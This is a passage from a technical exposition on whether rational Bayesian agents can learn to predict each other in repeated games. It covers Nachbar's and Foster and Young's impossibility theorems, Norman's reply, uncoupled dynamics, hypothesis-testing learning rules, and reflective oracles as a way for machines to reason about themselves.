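The 1997 theorem left open whether agents could avoid the impossibility result by randomising and settling for near-optimal play. The step from a randomising policy to a deterministic one can fail in this case, because a policy that occasionally takes a bad action can still be nearly optimal, while a deterministic policy that always takes that action may do very badly. Nachbar had proved the impossibility for such agents only in special cases, such as impatient agents whose class consists of all policies that a computer with a coin can carry out.

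The 2005 form of purity bounds the loss from replacing a randomising policy with a deterministic one. If a policy is within ε of optimal and takes an action with probability above ξ, then taking that action with certainty loses at most ε/ξ. Doing this in every round loses at most ε/((1 − δ)ξ), where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9 and ξ close to 1/2, this bound is about 20ε. In matching pennies, a deterministic policy's shortfall against its evil twin approaches 1/2 as forecasts improve, so the conflict remains for every ε below about 1/40.

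The later paper also weakened the definition of prediction and covered somewhat more games. It replaced the 1997 list of requirements, which Nachbar had called neutrality, with a shorter one. The new requirements are stricter in one respect, because ξ must now be the same for all policies and histories. Nachbar knew of no interesting case in which this makes a difference.

### Why computability plays no part

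The evil twin exists because the class contains relabelled copies of its own members, and the proof doesn't involve running a program. Any class that consists of all policies up to some level of complexity contains such copies, provided the level is the same for both agents. For any k, if each agent believes that the other remembers only the last k rounds, a best response needs a memory of more than k rounds. The same happens with the policies that a finite machine can carry out and with all computable policies.

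Nachbar relates this to a 1985 result by the statistician Philip Dawid. Roughly, if a Bayesian considers a suitably rich set of random processes possible, the Bayesian's forecasts are more complicated than any process in the set.

The failure occurs whether or not an agent's beliefs are computable, but it takes a different form in each case. Beliefs that cover every computable policy are themselves uncomputable, and in matching pennies no computable policy is close enough to a best response to them. An agent with computable beliefs can compute a nearly optimal policy, but if those beliefs cover a diverse class of opponents, the agent's policy lies outside that class, and an opponent with similar beliefs is not prepared for it.

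A stronger oracle alone changes nothing, but the construction with reflective oracles avoids the theorem because, as Leike points out, its class lacks purity.

### What the theorem says about actual learners

Nachbar's result limits which beliefs a Bayesian agent can justify as both open-minded and realistic, but it does not prove that learning agents fail to reach equilibrium. The survey article *Belief Learning* illustrates this with fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951 in which each player forecasts the opponent's next action from past frequencies. Such a player behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that the opponent's action probabilities never change. When two such players meet, both are wrong, because each adjusts its play to the other's history. Consistency fails, but a variant in which players only approximately optimise still converges to approximate equilibrium in all zero-sum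 games, including matching pennies.

In matching pennies, the original rule succeeds if the goal is to predict long-run frequencies, because each player comes to believe, correctly, that the other chooses each side half the time. It does less well at predicting individual moves, because the sequence of play is typically deterministic and contains patterns that neither player looks for. In some larger games even the frequencies never settle, and play follows cycles that the players miss but an observer would easily see.

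Some naivety of this kind is unavoidable. Nachbar shows that, in a variant of chicken, no beliefs satisfy a strong form of the principle that a rational agent should consider possible in others whatever it finds optimal for itself. In this game, a deterministic policy is its own evil twin, so an agent that could learn to predict a copy of itself would find that its policy was not a best response.

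Nachbar considered giving up the diversity condition because its definition does not depend on rewards. A prudent agent might have good reason to disregard some policies that are easy to describe but pointless to follow.

### The reply from optimizing learnability

Norman (2022) develops this idea in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. His example is the following game, shown here with the rewards halved.

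| | Agent 2 shows α | Agent 2 shows β |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shows α | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Agent 1 shows β | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent's maxmin is 0 and its minmax is 1/3, so Nachbar's theorem applies. The evil twin of "always α" also always shows α, and it also earns nothing. If the twin could predict its opponent and cared about its own rewards, it would switch to β. Norman argues that agents need not learn to predict a path of play that optimising agents would never produce. He replaces learnability with "optimizing learnability", which requires accurate forecasts only on the path that results when both agents follow nearly optimal policies from the class. He proves that optimizing learnability and consistency together are enough for play to approach an approximate equilibrium.

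The conflict now arises only if the twin is what Norman calls an evil genius, which harms the other agent while serving its own interests. The condition on the game changes too, because what a fixed action guarantees now depends only on the opponent's best replies to it. In the game above, the best reply to α is β, which gives agent 1 a reward of 1. This is well above 1/3, so the obstacle disappears. In matching pennies, the best reply to α is also β, but it gives agent 1 a reward of 0, so the obstacle remains. Norman proves that it remains for sufficiently impatient agents. He proves the same for agents of any patience if Nachbar's condition on the game holds and every nearly optimal pair of policies in the class keeps giving every action some probability.

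Norman also shows that the weaker requirement can be met. The example is a coordination game in which two actions form an equilibrium exactly when they are the same. Both agents know that policies depend on at most a certain number of past rounds, and they start with a uniform prior over all such policies. If this memory limit is high enough, the class contains nearly optimal policies that eventually randomise until the two actions match and then keep playing matching actions. The agents learn to predict this path. Other policies in the class would never produce a match, and the nearly optimal policies would not be close to optimal on the paths those produce, but optimising agents don't end up on those paths. The agents must know the memory limit because otherwise an opponent could keep doing something new forever.

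Because the condition is weaker, an agent with such beliefs is not guaranteed to learn to predict an opponent that acts against its own interests, even one whose policy is in the class. One can also no longer check learnability from the class and the prior alone, but must first work out which policies are nearly optimal given the beliefs. Norman's definition then concerns the play of one particular pair of those policies. This seems to bring back some of the coordination that Nachbar wanted to do without. The reply also does not avoid the impossibility in games like matching pennies, where equilibrium requires randomising.

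Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, builds on Norman's result to study agents based on large language models. These agents draw one hypothesis about the opponent from their posterior and respond to it, rather than calculating an exact best response. Kang proves that their play still approaches an equilibrium. The proof excludes the games that Norman found problematic and assumes that the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, so it doesn't explain how independently built agents would come to have such beliefs. The experiments don't explain this either, because they had the model Qwen 3.5-27B play against itself in five repeated games, and copies of one model are especially likely to have beliefs that include each other's strategies.

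Other replies change what the agents must learn or how they represent their beliefs. Yaw Nyarko argues in *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* that the conflict disappears in games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, provided that the players' possible types meet a certain condition and that one looks for equilibrium among beliefs instead of actual policies. Nachbar answers that a version of the theorem still holds in such games unless one assumes that the players are in equilibrium from the start. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent's hypotheses may describe only some features of its environment.

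## Foster and Young's theorem: slight uncertainty about payoffs defeats prediction

Nachbar's theorem restricts what agents believe, and Norman gets around it in some games by choosing their beliefs more cleverly. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that in games like matching pennies no choice of beliefs helps if each agent is slightly unsure of the other's rewards. At least one of two perfectly rational agents then never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use and however far ahead they look.

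### Matching pennies with private tastes

When two people play matching pennies for a dollar, both know that the equilibrium is to toss a fair coin, so rationality and prediction don't conflict. Foster and Young replace the dollar with four prizes, one for each combination of heads and tails: an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke and a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each of the prizes, but not how much the other player likes them.

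The theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Before play begins, each reward gets a small error, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on an interval of width λ around zero. The errors stay fixed while the agents repeat the game forever. Both agents know the distribution and see all actions, but each sees only its own rewards.

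Each agent has a forecasting rule, which turns the history into probabilities for the opponent's next action. The rule need not be Bayesian, but it can use only what the agent knows. Since the errors are independent, an agent can't learn about the opponent's rewards from its own, so its forecasts don't depend on its own rewards. Given these forecasts, the agent plays exactly optimally after every history, with any discount factor below 1.

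An agent learns to predict if the squared difference between its forecasts and the opponent's actual action probabilities, averaged over time, tends to zero, so it can still make bad forecasts occasionally. The test for equilibrium also allows occasional departures. It measures how far the agents' action probabilities in each round are from the nearest ones that occur in any round of any Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and requires only that the average squared distance tend to zero.

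If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the errors, with probability 1, some agent never learns to predict and play does not come close to equilibrium.

### Why exact indifference never happens

The argument is simplest for myopic agents, who care only about the current round. The economist James Jordan used it in 1993 to show that such agents cannot learn equilibria that require randomising. Suppose agent 2, who wants the sides to differ, has these rewards.

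| | Agent 2 shows α | Agent 2 shows β |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shows α | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Agent 1 shows β | 0.97 | 0.02 |

If agent 2 forecasts that agent 1 will show α with probability p, agent 2 expects a payoff of 0.97 − 0.96p from showing α and 0.02 + 0.96p from showing β. These are equal only if p is exactly 95/192 (about 0.4948). At a forecast of 0.495, β is better by 0.0004, and a perfectly rational agent will show β with certainty.

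The probability that a forecast exactly equals the critical value is zero, because the critical value varies continuously with agent 2's rewards, while the possible forecasts form a countable set that doesn't depend on those rewards. The set is countable because only finitely many histories are possible at each round. After ten rounds, for example, there are 4¹⁰, so agent 2's rule can produce at most about a million different forecasts at that point.

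Myopic agents therefore never randomise, and one of them loses each round. If the sides match, agent 2 loses. It chose its side because it thought agent 1 would show the other side with probability at least about 1/2, but the true probability was 0. If the sides differ, agent 1 loses after making the corresponding mistake. So at least one forecast is off by about 1/2 or more in every round, and the average errors cannot both go to zero.

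To play the equilibrium, agent 1 would have to show α with probability exactly 95/192, a number that depends on rewards it never sees. Learning from past frequencies, as in fictitious play, doesn't help, because each agent then forecasts that the other will randomise, when both actually choose a side with certainty.

### Agents who plan ahead

Patient agents might follow deterministic rules, such as punishing certain moves, that are at least sometimes predictable. When a patient agent randomises, it is indifferent between whole plans rather than single actions, so the simple equation above no longer applies. Foster and Young deal with both problems by showing that good prediction would force the two agents to randomise for many rounds in a row.

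Suppose that, with positive probability, both agents learn to predict. Then after some history, both sets of forecasts are almost certain to be extremely accurate for the next 100 rounds. Let the discount factor be 0.9, so later rounds hardly matter. Each agent can secure a value of about 1/2 by tossing a coin. The two rewards in each round sum to about 1, and since the forecasts are accurate, the agents' expected rewards must also sum to about 1. Neither agent can then expect much more than 1/2.

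If agent 1 were nearly certain to show α in the next round, agent 2 would foresee this. Agent 2 could then win that round and toss a coin from then on, which is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. This contradicts the fact that agent 2 can expect less than 0.55 from an optimal policy. So both agents must give each side a non-negligible probability. The same reasoning applies after every outcome of that round, and to later rounds as long as enough accurate rounds remain. Both agents must therefore randomise in each of the first 50 rounds, whatever happens in them.

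An agent that does this must be indifferent between showing α in all 50 rounds and showing β in all 50, if it plays optimally afterward. Suppose chance had added an extra w to agent 1's reward for showing α, whatever agent 2 does. The first 50 rounds carry 99.5% of the weight, so the plan with α gains at least 0.995w and the plan with β gains at most 0.005w. The forecasts stay the same because they don't depend on the agent's rewards. The two plans can therefore be equally good for at most one value of w, and a continuous draw equals that value with probability zero. There are only countably many histories, so the probability that a tie occurs after even one of them is also zero.

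The result about equilibrium follows in the same way. In every equilibrium of the slightly perturbed game, both agents play each side with at least some fixed probability in every round, so staying close to equilibrium would require long runs of randomising. The proof rules out only these long runs, so patient agents may still randomise occasionally.

### How the assumptions differ from Nachbar's

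Nachbar's theorem shows that beliefs cannot meet several conditions at once, whereas Foster and Young's theorem applies even to beliefs that are as good as the available information allows. An agent with such beliefs makes forecasts that correctly account for everything play has revealed about the opponent's rewards. Jordan had shown that these forecasts converge to the set of equilibria. But a forecast that is right about the possible opponents as a group can still be wrong about nearly every one of them. If half of the opponents that fit the history would show α and half β, the correct forecast is 50%, although the actual opponent is certain of its choice. This failure can occur in the equilibrium among beliefs that Nyarko proposed.

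The theorem is general about beliefs but relies on two other assumptions, which Young (2016) calls crucial in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*. One is that the unknown rewards could lie anywhere in some interval. If the rewards came from a known finite or countable set, an agent could take every possibility into account and so satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition on beliefs.

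The other assumption is that the agents optimise exactly. An agent that doesn't care about a payoff difference of 0.0004 can choose between its actions at random, and the proof then fails. Nachbar's 2005 theorem, by contrast, still holds for agents that are only approximately optimal. Young considers ignorance of the other agent's rewards the more important assumption, because it is realistic, while there is little evidence that people optimise exactly. Because it assumes exact optimisation, the theorem does not directly apply to real agents, who can usually only estimate the value of their actions.

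Even exact optimisers can avoid Foster and Young's impossibility result if they use reflective oracles because, as Leike notes, such an oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

Foster and Young also extend the result to all finite games if the errors are normally distributed, but then the failure occurs only with some positive probability. It can occur because large enough errors can turn any game into one that resembles matching pennies. The probability may be negligible. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.01, some would have to be at least twenty standard deviations in size to turn the earlier prisoner's dilemma into such a game.

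### Uncoupled dynamics

Agents that don't optimise can run into a similar obstacle. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies rules by which players gradually adjust their action probabilities. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current probabilities, but not on the other players' payoffs. Without this restriction, the players could calculate an equilibrium and move towards it.

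Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to the current probabilities.

Foster and Young's proof uses a three-player game devised by Jordan, in which each player chooses between two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. Differing earns 1 and matching earns 0. In the only equilibrium, all three players choose each action half the time.

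Suppose players 2 and 3 are at 50%, but player 1 now chooses its first action 52% of the time. Consider a second game in which player 3 earns about 1.083 instead of 1 for differing when player 1 takes its second action. In this game, player 3 is indifferent when player 1 is at 52%, so the current position is the equilibrium. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must leave player 1 there. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at 52% in the original game.

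The same holds for the other two players, so no player directly corrects their own deviation. For small deviations from equilibrium, the growth rates in different directions add up to the sum of these direct corrections, which is zero, so the rates cannot all be negative. Apart from borderline cases that the theorem's assumptions exclude, some deviation must grow, and play moves away from equilibrium.

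Uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in some families of games, such as zero-sum games, where a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from its own. They can also reach correlated equilibria in all games. In these equilibria, players may coordinate their actions through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. To reach them, players can simply shift towards actions they regret not having taken. The long-run frequencies of play then approach the set of correlated equilibria, even if behaviour in individual rounds never settles.

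Rules that use randomness and a little memory can avoid the 2003 theorem's impossibility result. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that leads players to equilibrium in every game that has one in fixed actions. A player repeats its action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Eventually the players reach an equilibrium twice in a row by chance and then stay there. Remembering only one round is not enough in general.

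Equilibria that require randomising are harder to reach. No uncoupled rule that always looks at the same number of past rounds can guarantee that the players' action probabilities converge to an approximate equilibrium. But a finite memory is enough if a player can use it to store a successful pattern permanently.

### Learning by testing hypotheses

Foster and Young had already found in *Learning with Hazy Beliefs* (1996) that in many games play does not converge to equilibrium if players are rational, predict well and learn deterministically, meaning that the initial conditions and the data completely determine their beliefs. In 2003 they published a learning rule that is neither exactly rational nor deterministic. Young describes it for two players as follows.

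1. Choose a model of the opponent at random. A model gives each of the opponent's actions a fixed probability.
2. Play a smoothed best response to the model. This favours the actions that look better, but shifts gradually from one action to another as their values change.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s, where s is a large number.
4. During a test, record the opponent's actions for s rounds. If their frequencies differ from the model by more than a tolerance τ, return to step 1. Otherwise, keep the model and return to step 2.

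Suppose two agents play ordinary matching pennies with s = 10,000 and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Each agent favors the side with the higher expected reward under its model, showing it with probability 1/2 + 4d, capped at 99%, where d is the difference in expected reward between the two sides. Agent 1's model is that agent 2 shows α 70% of the time, and agent 2's model is that agent 1 shows α 20% of the time. Both agents then show α 99% of the time, and each will reject its model at the next test.

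Now suppose the random choices produce models of 50.3% and 49.8%. Agent 1 then shows α 52.4% of the time and agent 2 shows it 51.6% of the time. Neither agent could gain more than about 0.025 a round by changing its behaviour, so they are close to equilibrium. They will stay there for a long time, because both models are within the tolerance and tests of 10,000 rounds will very rarely reject them.

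For any finite game and any ε > 0, if s is large enough and τ small enough, play is an ε-equilibrium in at least a fraction 1 − ε of all rounds. If s and τ stay fixed, the agents still leave equilibrium occasionally. If they slowly increase s and reduce τ, the probability that they are close to an equilibrium tends to 1.

The models are never quite true, because they leave out the possibility that the opponent will change its behaviour. They work because each agent changes its behaviour so rarely that the other has time to measure it. But finding them takes a long time. In the example, only about one pair of models in 6,500 would pass both tests, so the agents might need many millions of rounds to find one.

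*Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) gives a rule for two-player games that doesn't require an agent to know it has an opponent. The agent mostly follows one set of action probabilities but occasionally tries an action at random. If some action earns clearly more in these trials than the agent earns otherwise, it picks a new set of probabilities at random. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) proves that another version of hypothesis testing converges in general finite games and influences which equilibrium the players reach.

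An agent that understands such a rule may prefer not to use it, even if the rule works when everyone uses it. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, proves that no uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium in all finite games gives every player an incentive to adopt it when the others do. His players care about their long-run average payoff. The proof uses a game like the following, shown with the payoffs divided by 20.

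| | Agent 2 plays left | Agent 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays top | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| Agent 1 plays bottom | 0.75, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.30 |

Top is always better for agent 1, and agent 2's best reply to top is right, so in equilibrium both agents earn 0.65. If agent 1 instead earned 0.85 and 0.70 from playing bottom, the equilibrium would be bottom and left. An uncoupled learner in the role of agent 2 can tell which of the two games it is in only from agent 1's behaviour. Agent 1 can therefore act as it would in the other game until agent 2 learns to play left, and earn 0.75 instead of 0.65.

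Schipper finds exceptions in games where one outcome is best for everyone, and in games where each player can choose well without considering the other.

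## Reflective oracles: how machines can answer questions about themselves

An oracle for the halting problem lets a machine predict ordinary programs but not other machines that use the same oracle. A stronger oracle can handle those machines, but not machines that use the stronger oracle itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that can answer questions about machines that use that same oracle. It avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument by answering some questions at random.

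### The definition

The machines are programs that can toss coins and call the oracle. A question to the oracle consists of a machine T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T, which may itself call the oracle, outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p.

Suppose first that T always halts and outputs 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it answers 1 whenever the probability that T outputs 1 is greater than p, and 0 whenever that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random, with any odds. Calls are independent, even when they repeat a question, so the probability of answering 1 to each question describes the oracle completely.

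A program can contain a copy of its own code, so a machine can query the oracle about itself. Suppose a machine T queries whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, T would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, T would output 1 less than half the time, so q would have to be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

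The oracle's probability of answering 1 depends on the threshold. If T queries the oracle with p = 0.7 and outputs the opposite of the answer, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.3, so T outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

Asking many times does not help the machine. Suppose it asks the question with p = 1/2 repeatedly, 1,001 times in all, and outputs the less frequent answer. Its probability of outputting 1 falls steeply as q rises past 1/2, but is still 1/2 at q = 1/2, so the oracle can still consistently answer with a fair coin flip.

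### Why reflective oracles exist

For a machine that makes a limited number of calls, all with one question about itself, a suitable oracle exists by continuity. Let f(q) be the probability that the machine outputs 1 when the oracle answers 1 with probability q. If f(1) is at least p, the oracle can always answer 1. If f(0) is at most p, it can always answer 0. Otherwise f(0) is above p and f(1) is below it, so f(q) equals p for some q between 0 and 1, and the oracle can answer 1 with that probability.

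The full oracle has to answer infinitely many questions that depend on one another. Fallenstein and colleagues start with two lists of guesses: the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each question, and each machine's probability of outputting 1. These guesses determine which revised lists are permitted. The oracle's revised probability of answering 1 must be 1 if the machine's listed probability exceeds the question's threshold p, must be 0 if it is below p, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A machine's revised probability depends on its next step. After a coin toss, for instance, it is the average of the listed probabilities for the two ways the machine might continue, and after an oracle call, that average is weighted by the oracle's listed answer probabilities.

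A pair of lists that is among its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. Such a fixed point exists by Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem requires that any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted. At an exact tie, both 0 and 1 are permitted, so every value between them must be too, which is why the oracle needs random answers. John Nash used Kakutani's original theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

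Some finite sets of questions can be answered by solving a game. Suppose the machines in n questions call the oracle only on those same questions, at most B times each. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players in which every Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers. For the machine that reverses the oracle's answer, the game has three players. Player 1 receives 1/2 for playing 0 and the machine's output for playing 1. Player 2's action stands for the oracle's answer, and the machine outputs 1 when player 2 plays 0. In equilibrium, a variant of matching pennies against player 3 makes player 2 play 1 with the same probability as player 1. If player 1 always played 1, the machine would output 0, and player 1 would do better by playing 0. If player 1 always played 0, the machine would output 1, and player 1 would do better by playing 1. In equilibrium, players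 1 and 2 therefore play each action half the time.

### Machines that may never halt

The definition extends to machines that sometimes run forever. The oracle must answer 1 if T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and must answer 0 if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise it may give either answer.

If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.5 and 0 for every p above 0.8. The version that Wyeth and colleagues use also requires a single cut-off between these values where the answers change from 1 to 0. If the cut-off is 0.6, another machine can find it by binary search.

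| p in the question | Answer | The cut-off lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | 1 | 0.5625 and 0.625 |

After ten questions, the remaining interval is 1/1024 wide. The search cannot get stuck because it never runs T. If a question is about the cut-off itself, the answer may be random, but the cut-off is an endpoint of both halves, so the search still converges to it.

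The cut-off turns T into a full probability distribution, called the completion of T, which gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.4. The completion divides the probability that T runs forever between the two outputs, so neither becomes less likely than before. Any other machine that queries the oracle about T gets the same completion. In the original 2016 version by Leike and colleagues, the oracle may answer at random when asked about any probability between 0.5 and 0.8, so the search may end at different points, and the completion uses their average. For machines with more than two possible outputs, Wyeth and colleagues have the oracle answer questions about each output separately and require the cut-offs to add up to 1.

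Completion removes two obstacles that made the mixture over all computable environments uncomputable. A program can list all machines and let the oracle complete each one, so it no longer needs a list of those that always return an answer. Each prediction is also divided by the probability of the symbols so far, which a machine can now approximate to any accuracy instead of only from below. A machine can therefore compute lower bounds that converge to the mixture's predictions, and the oracle can complete these predictions in turn. The next section uses such a mixture to solve the grain of truth problem.

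### Choosing an action with one question

A reflective oracle also settles the exact ties that can keep an agent from ever choosing between two actions, and the agent needs only one question. Let V(α) and V(β) be the values of taking action α or β and acting optimally afterwards. The agent asks about a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and takes α if the oracle says that this is greater than 1/2, and β otherwise. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle must answer 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2. The oracle may then give either answer, and either action is optimal.

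The machine has to output 1 with a probability that it can only approximate. It can draw a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit while it narrows down the probability, until it is clear which is smaller. It then outputs 1 if the random number is smaller and 0 if it is larger. This takes finite time with probability 1, even when the two actions have equal value, because the machine never has to compare those values. If there are more than two actions, the agent compares the best one so far with the next, so five actions take four questions.

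Leike and colleagues use this method to prove that if a machine with a reflective oracle can compute an environment, then a machine with the same oracle can compute an optimal policy for it. They assume that the discount weight remaining after any given time is computable, so the machine can calculate how far ahead to look for a given accuracy. Choosing an optimal action is then no harder than predicting the environment, whereas for AIXI exact ties raised the upper bound by one level.

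The method also works when the environment contains another agent that uses it. Suppose two such agents, who know each other's programs, play one round of matching pennies, where agent 1 shows α with probability s and agent 2 shows α with probability r. Agent 1 wants the sides to match, so it expects a reward of r from showing α and 1 − r from showing β, and its question to the oracle reduces to whether r is greater than 1/2. Agent 2 wants the sides to differ, so its question reduces to whether 1 − s is greater than 1/2. If r were greater than 1/2, agent 1 would always show α and agent 2 would always show β, which would make r equal to 0, a contradiction. If r were less than 1/2, the same reasoning would make it equal to 1. So r must be 1/2, and a similar argument gives s = 1/2. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. The endless chain of simulations never starts, because simulating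 agent 2 only requires simulating a single call to the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for every finite game played once. The agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers the agents' questions consistently. The theory doesn't need a list of players, since each agent treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that also predict themselves as part of the world.

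### A search that converges to a reflective oracle

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to calculate its answers. Wyeth and colleagues remark that the answers might have been outside the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so an ordinary program can produce answer probabilities that converge to the right ones.

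The program lists all possible questions and works with partial oracles. A partial oracle at level k covers only the first k questions, and answers 1 to each with a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. There are finitely many partial oracles at each level, for example 3 at level 1, 25 at level 2 and 729 at level 3.

To test a partial oracle, the program calculates lower bounds on the output probabilities of each machine in the first k questions. It runs each machine for at most k steps, following every possible result of its coin tosses and oracle calls, and abandons any branch that reaches a question beyond the first k. If the partial oracle answers 1 with probability v, the program counts only v − 1/2ᵏ for the answer 1 and 1 − v − 1/2ᵏ for the answer 0 (or zero if these are negative), to allow for later changes to v. The partial oracle fails the test if these bounds show that one of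 its answers breaks the rules.

The program starts with a passing partial oracle at level 1 and tries to extend it one level at a time. Each extension covers one more question and may change each earlier probability by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no extension passes, the program goes back to an earlier level and tries another option.

The search never runs out of options, because rounding the answer probabilities of a true reflective oracle gives a partial oracle that passes at every level. This step still relies on the fixed-point theorem. Each level has only finitely many options, so the program revises its choice there only finitely often. Once the choices have settled, all changes after level k add up to at most 1/2ᵏ, so the probabilities converge. The lower bounds rise to the true output probabilities, so if a machine outputs 1 with probability greater than p, this becomes detectable at some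 level, and the answer must be 1 from then on. The same holds for 0, so the limit is a reflective oracle. The margin used here follows Wyeth and colleagues, and it has to be this large for the lower bounds to keep rising. The 2016 proof used a margin half as large, which is not quite enough.

For the machine that reverses its answer, the search narrows towards v = 1/2. Suppose the machine's question with p = 1/2 comes first in the list and the machine needs at most three steps. At level 3 the margin is 1/8. If v is 1/4, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least 1 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 5/8. The oracle should then answer 1 with certainty, so v = 1/4 fails. Only 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 pass. At level 4 the passing values are 7/16, 1/2 and 9/16, and at level 10 they lie within 1/1024 of 1/2. A search that chose 3/8 at level 3 can continue with 7/16, then 15/32, and keep approaching 1/2.

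The program cannot tell when its choices have settled, because a dead end may appear only many levels later.

### What these oracles cannot do

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a machine could calculate the oracle's probability of answering 1 to a question instead of calling the oracle. The machine could estimate this probability, to within 1/3, for the question of whether its own output is 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The machine uses no randomness, so its output is certain, and the oracle's answer must be certain too. An error of 1/3 is small enough to tell the two possible answers apart, so the machine always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. The same argument fails for a machine that calls the oracle, because each call returns only one random answer.

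*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a variant that is computable because it only has to answer accurately about machines that run for a sufficiently short time.

A reflective oracle is also not, in general, a halting oracle. If some machine could decide whether any given program halts with error probability below 1/2, whichever reflective oracle it used, then asking the oracle about that machine with p = 1/2 would give the right answer with certainty. A machine using the limit-computable reflective oracle could therefore solve the halting problem, which would let it calculate any limit-computable function to any accuracy. It could then calculate the oracle's answer probability for a question about itself and do the opposite, which gives the same contradiction as before.

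The consistent guessing problem is to guess the output of a program that returns true, returns false or never halts. The guess must be right if the program halts and can be anything if it doesn't. A reflective oracle solves this problem for deterministic programs when queried with p = 1/2, although it may answer at random if the program never halts. No computer can solve the problem for all programs, but the Alignment Forum post *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* proves that an oracle for it would still not be enough to solve the halting problem.

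The proof is about machines that consult such guesses. If a machine halts whatever permissible guesses it receives, a program can eventually confirm this by searching through proofs, so a halting oracle can decide whether a given machine of this kind always halts. If guesses were enough to solve the halting problem, one could rewrite any machine with a halting oracle as a machine that uses guesses. A halting oracle could then decide whether machines with a halting oracle halt, which the diagonal argument rules out.

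Some deterministic policy is always optimal, but a machine with a reflective oracle often cannot compute one. Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that diagonalises against every deterministic policy computed with the oracle. The same idea gives an environment in which any optimal policy that such a machine computes must be random. The environment uses a list of all these machines. In round t, it queries the oracle on whether the tth machine, given the history so far, takes action α with probability greater than 1/2. It gives a reward of 1 for β if the answer is yes and for α if the answer is no, and nothing for the other action. The discount factor is below 1/2, so a reward of 1 now is worth more than all later rewards together.

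Any policy computed with the oracle is on the list, say as the 50th machine. If it took α with probability greater than 1/2 in round 50, the environment would certainly reward β, so an optimal policy would have to take β. If it took α with probability less than 1/2, an optimal policy would have to take α. An optimal policy must therefore take each action with probability exactly 1/2 in that round. This is also why the class of such policies lacks the purity that Nachbar's theorem requires.

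### Many oracles and an open question

Usually more than one oracle satisfies the definition. If a machine queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the answer, the oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0 or toss a fair coin. The same is true in games with several equilibria. Suppose two agents each get a reward of 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Under one reflective oracle both choose α, under another both choose β, and under a third each tosses a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a finite game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. The result depends on the agents sharing an oracle, because agents with different oracles could fail to coordinate.

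If a machine runs forever on every input, the oracle has even more freedom and can complete it in any way. Wyeth and colleagues show that every such choice extends to a full reflective oracle. The completion could even be 1 on exactly the inputs that are halting programs, and a machine could then use that oracle to solve the halting problem. By the argument above, such an oracle cannot be limit-computable.

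It follows that a machine with the right reflective oracle can compute any given probability distribution over sequences of symbols. No single oracle works for every distribution, because there are uncountably many distributions and only countably many machines.

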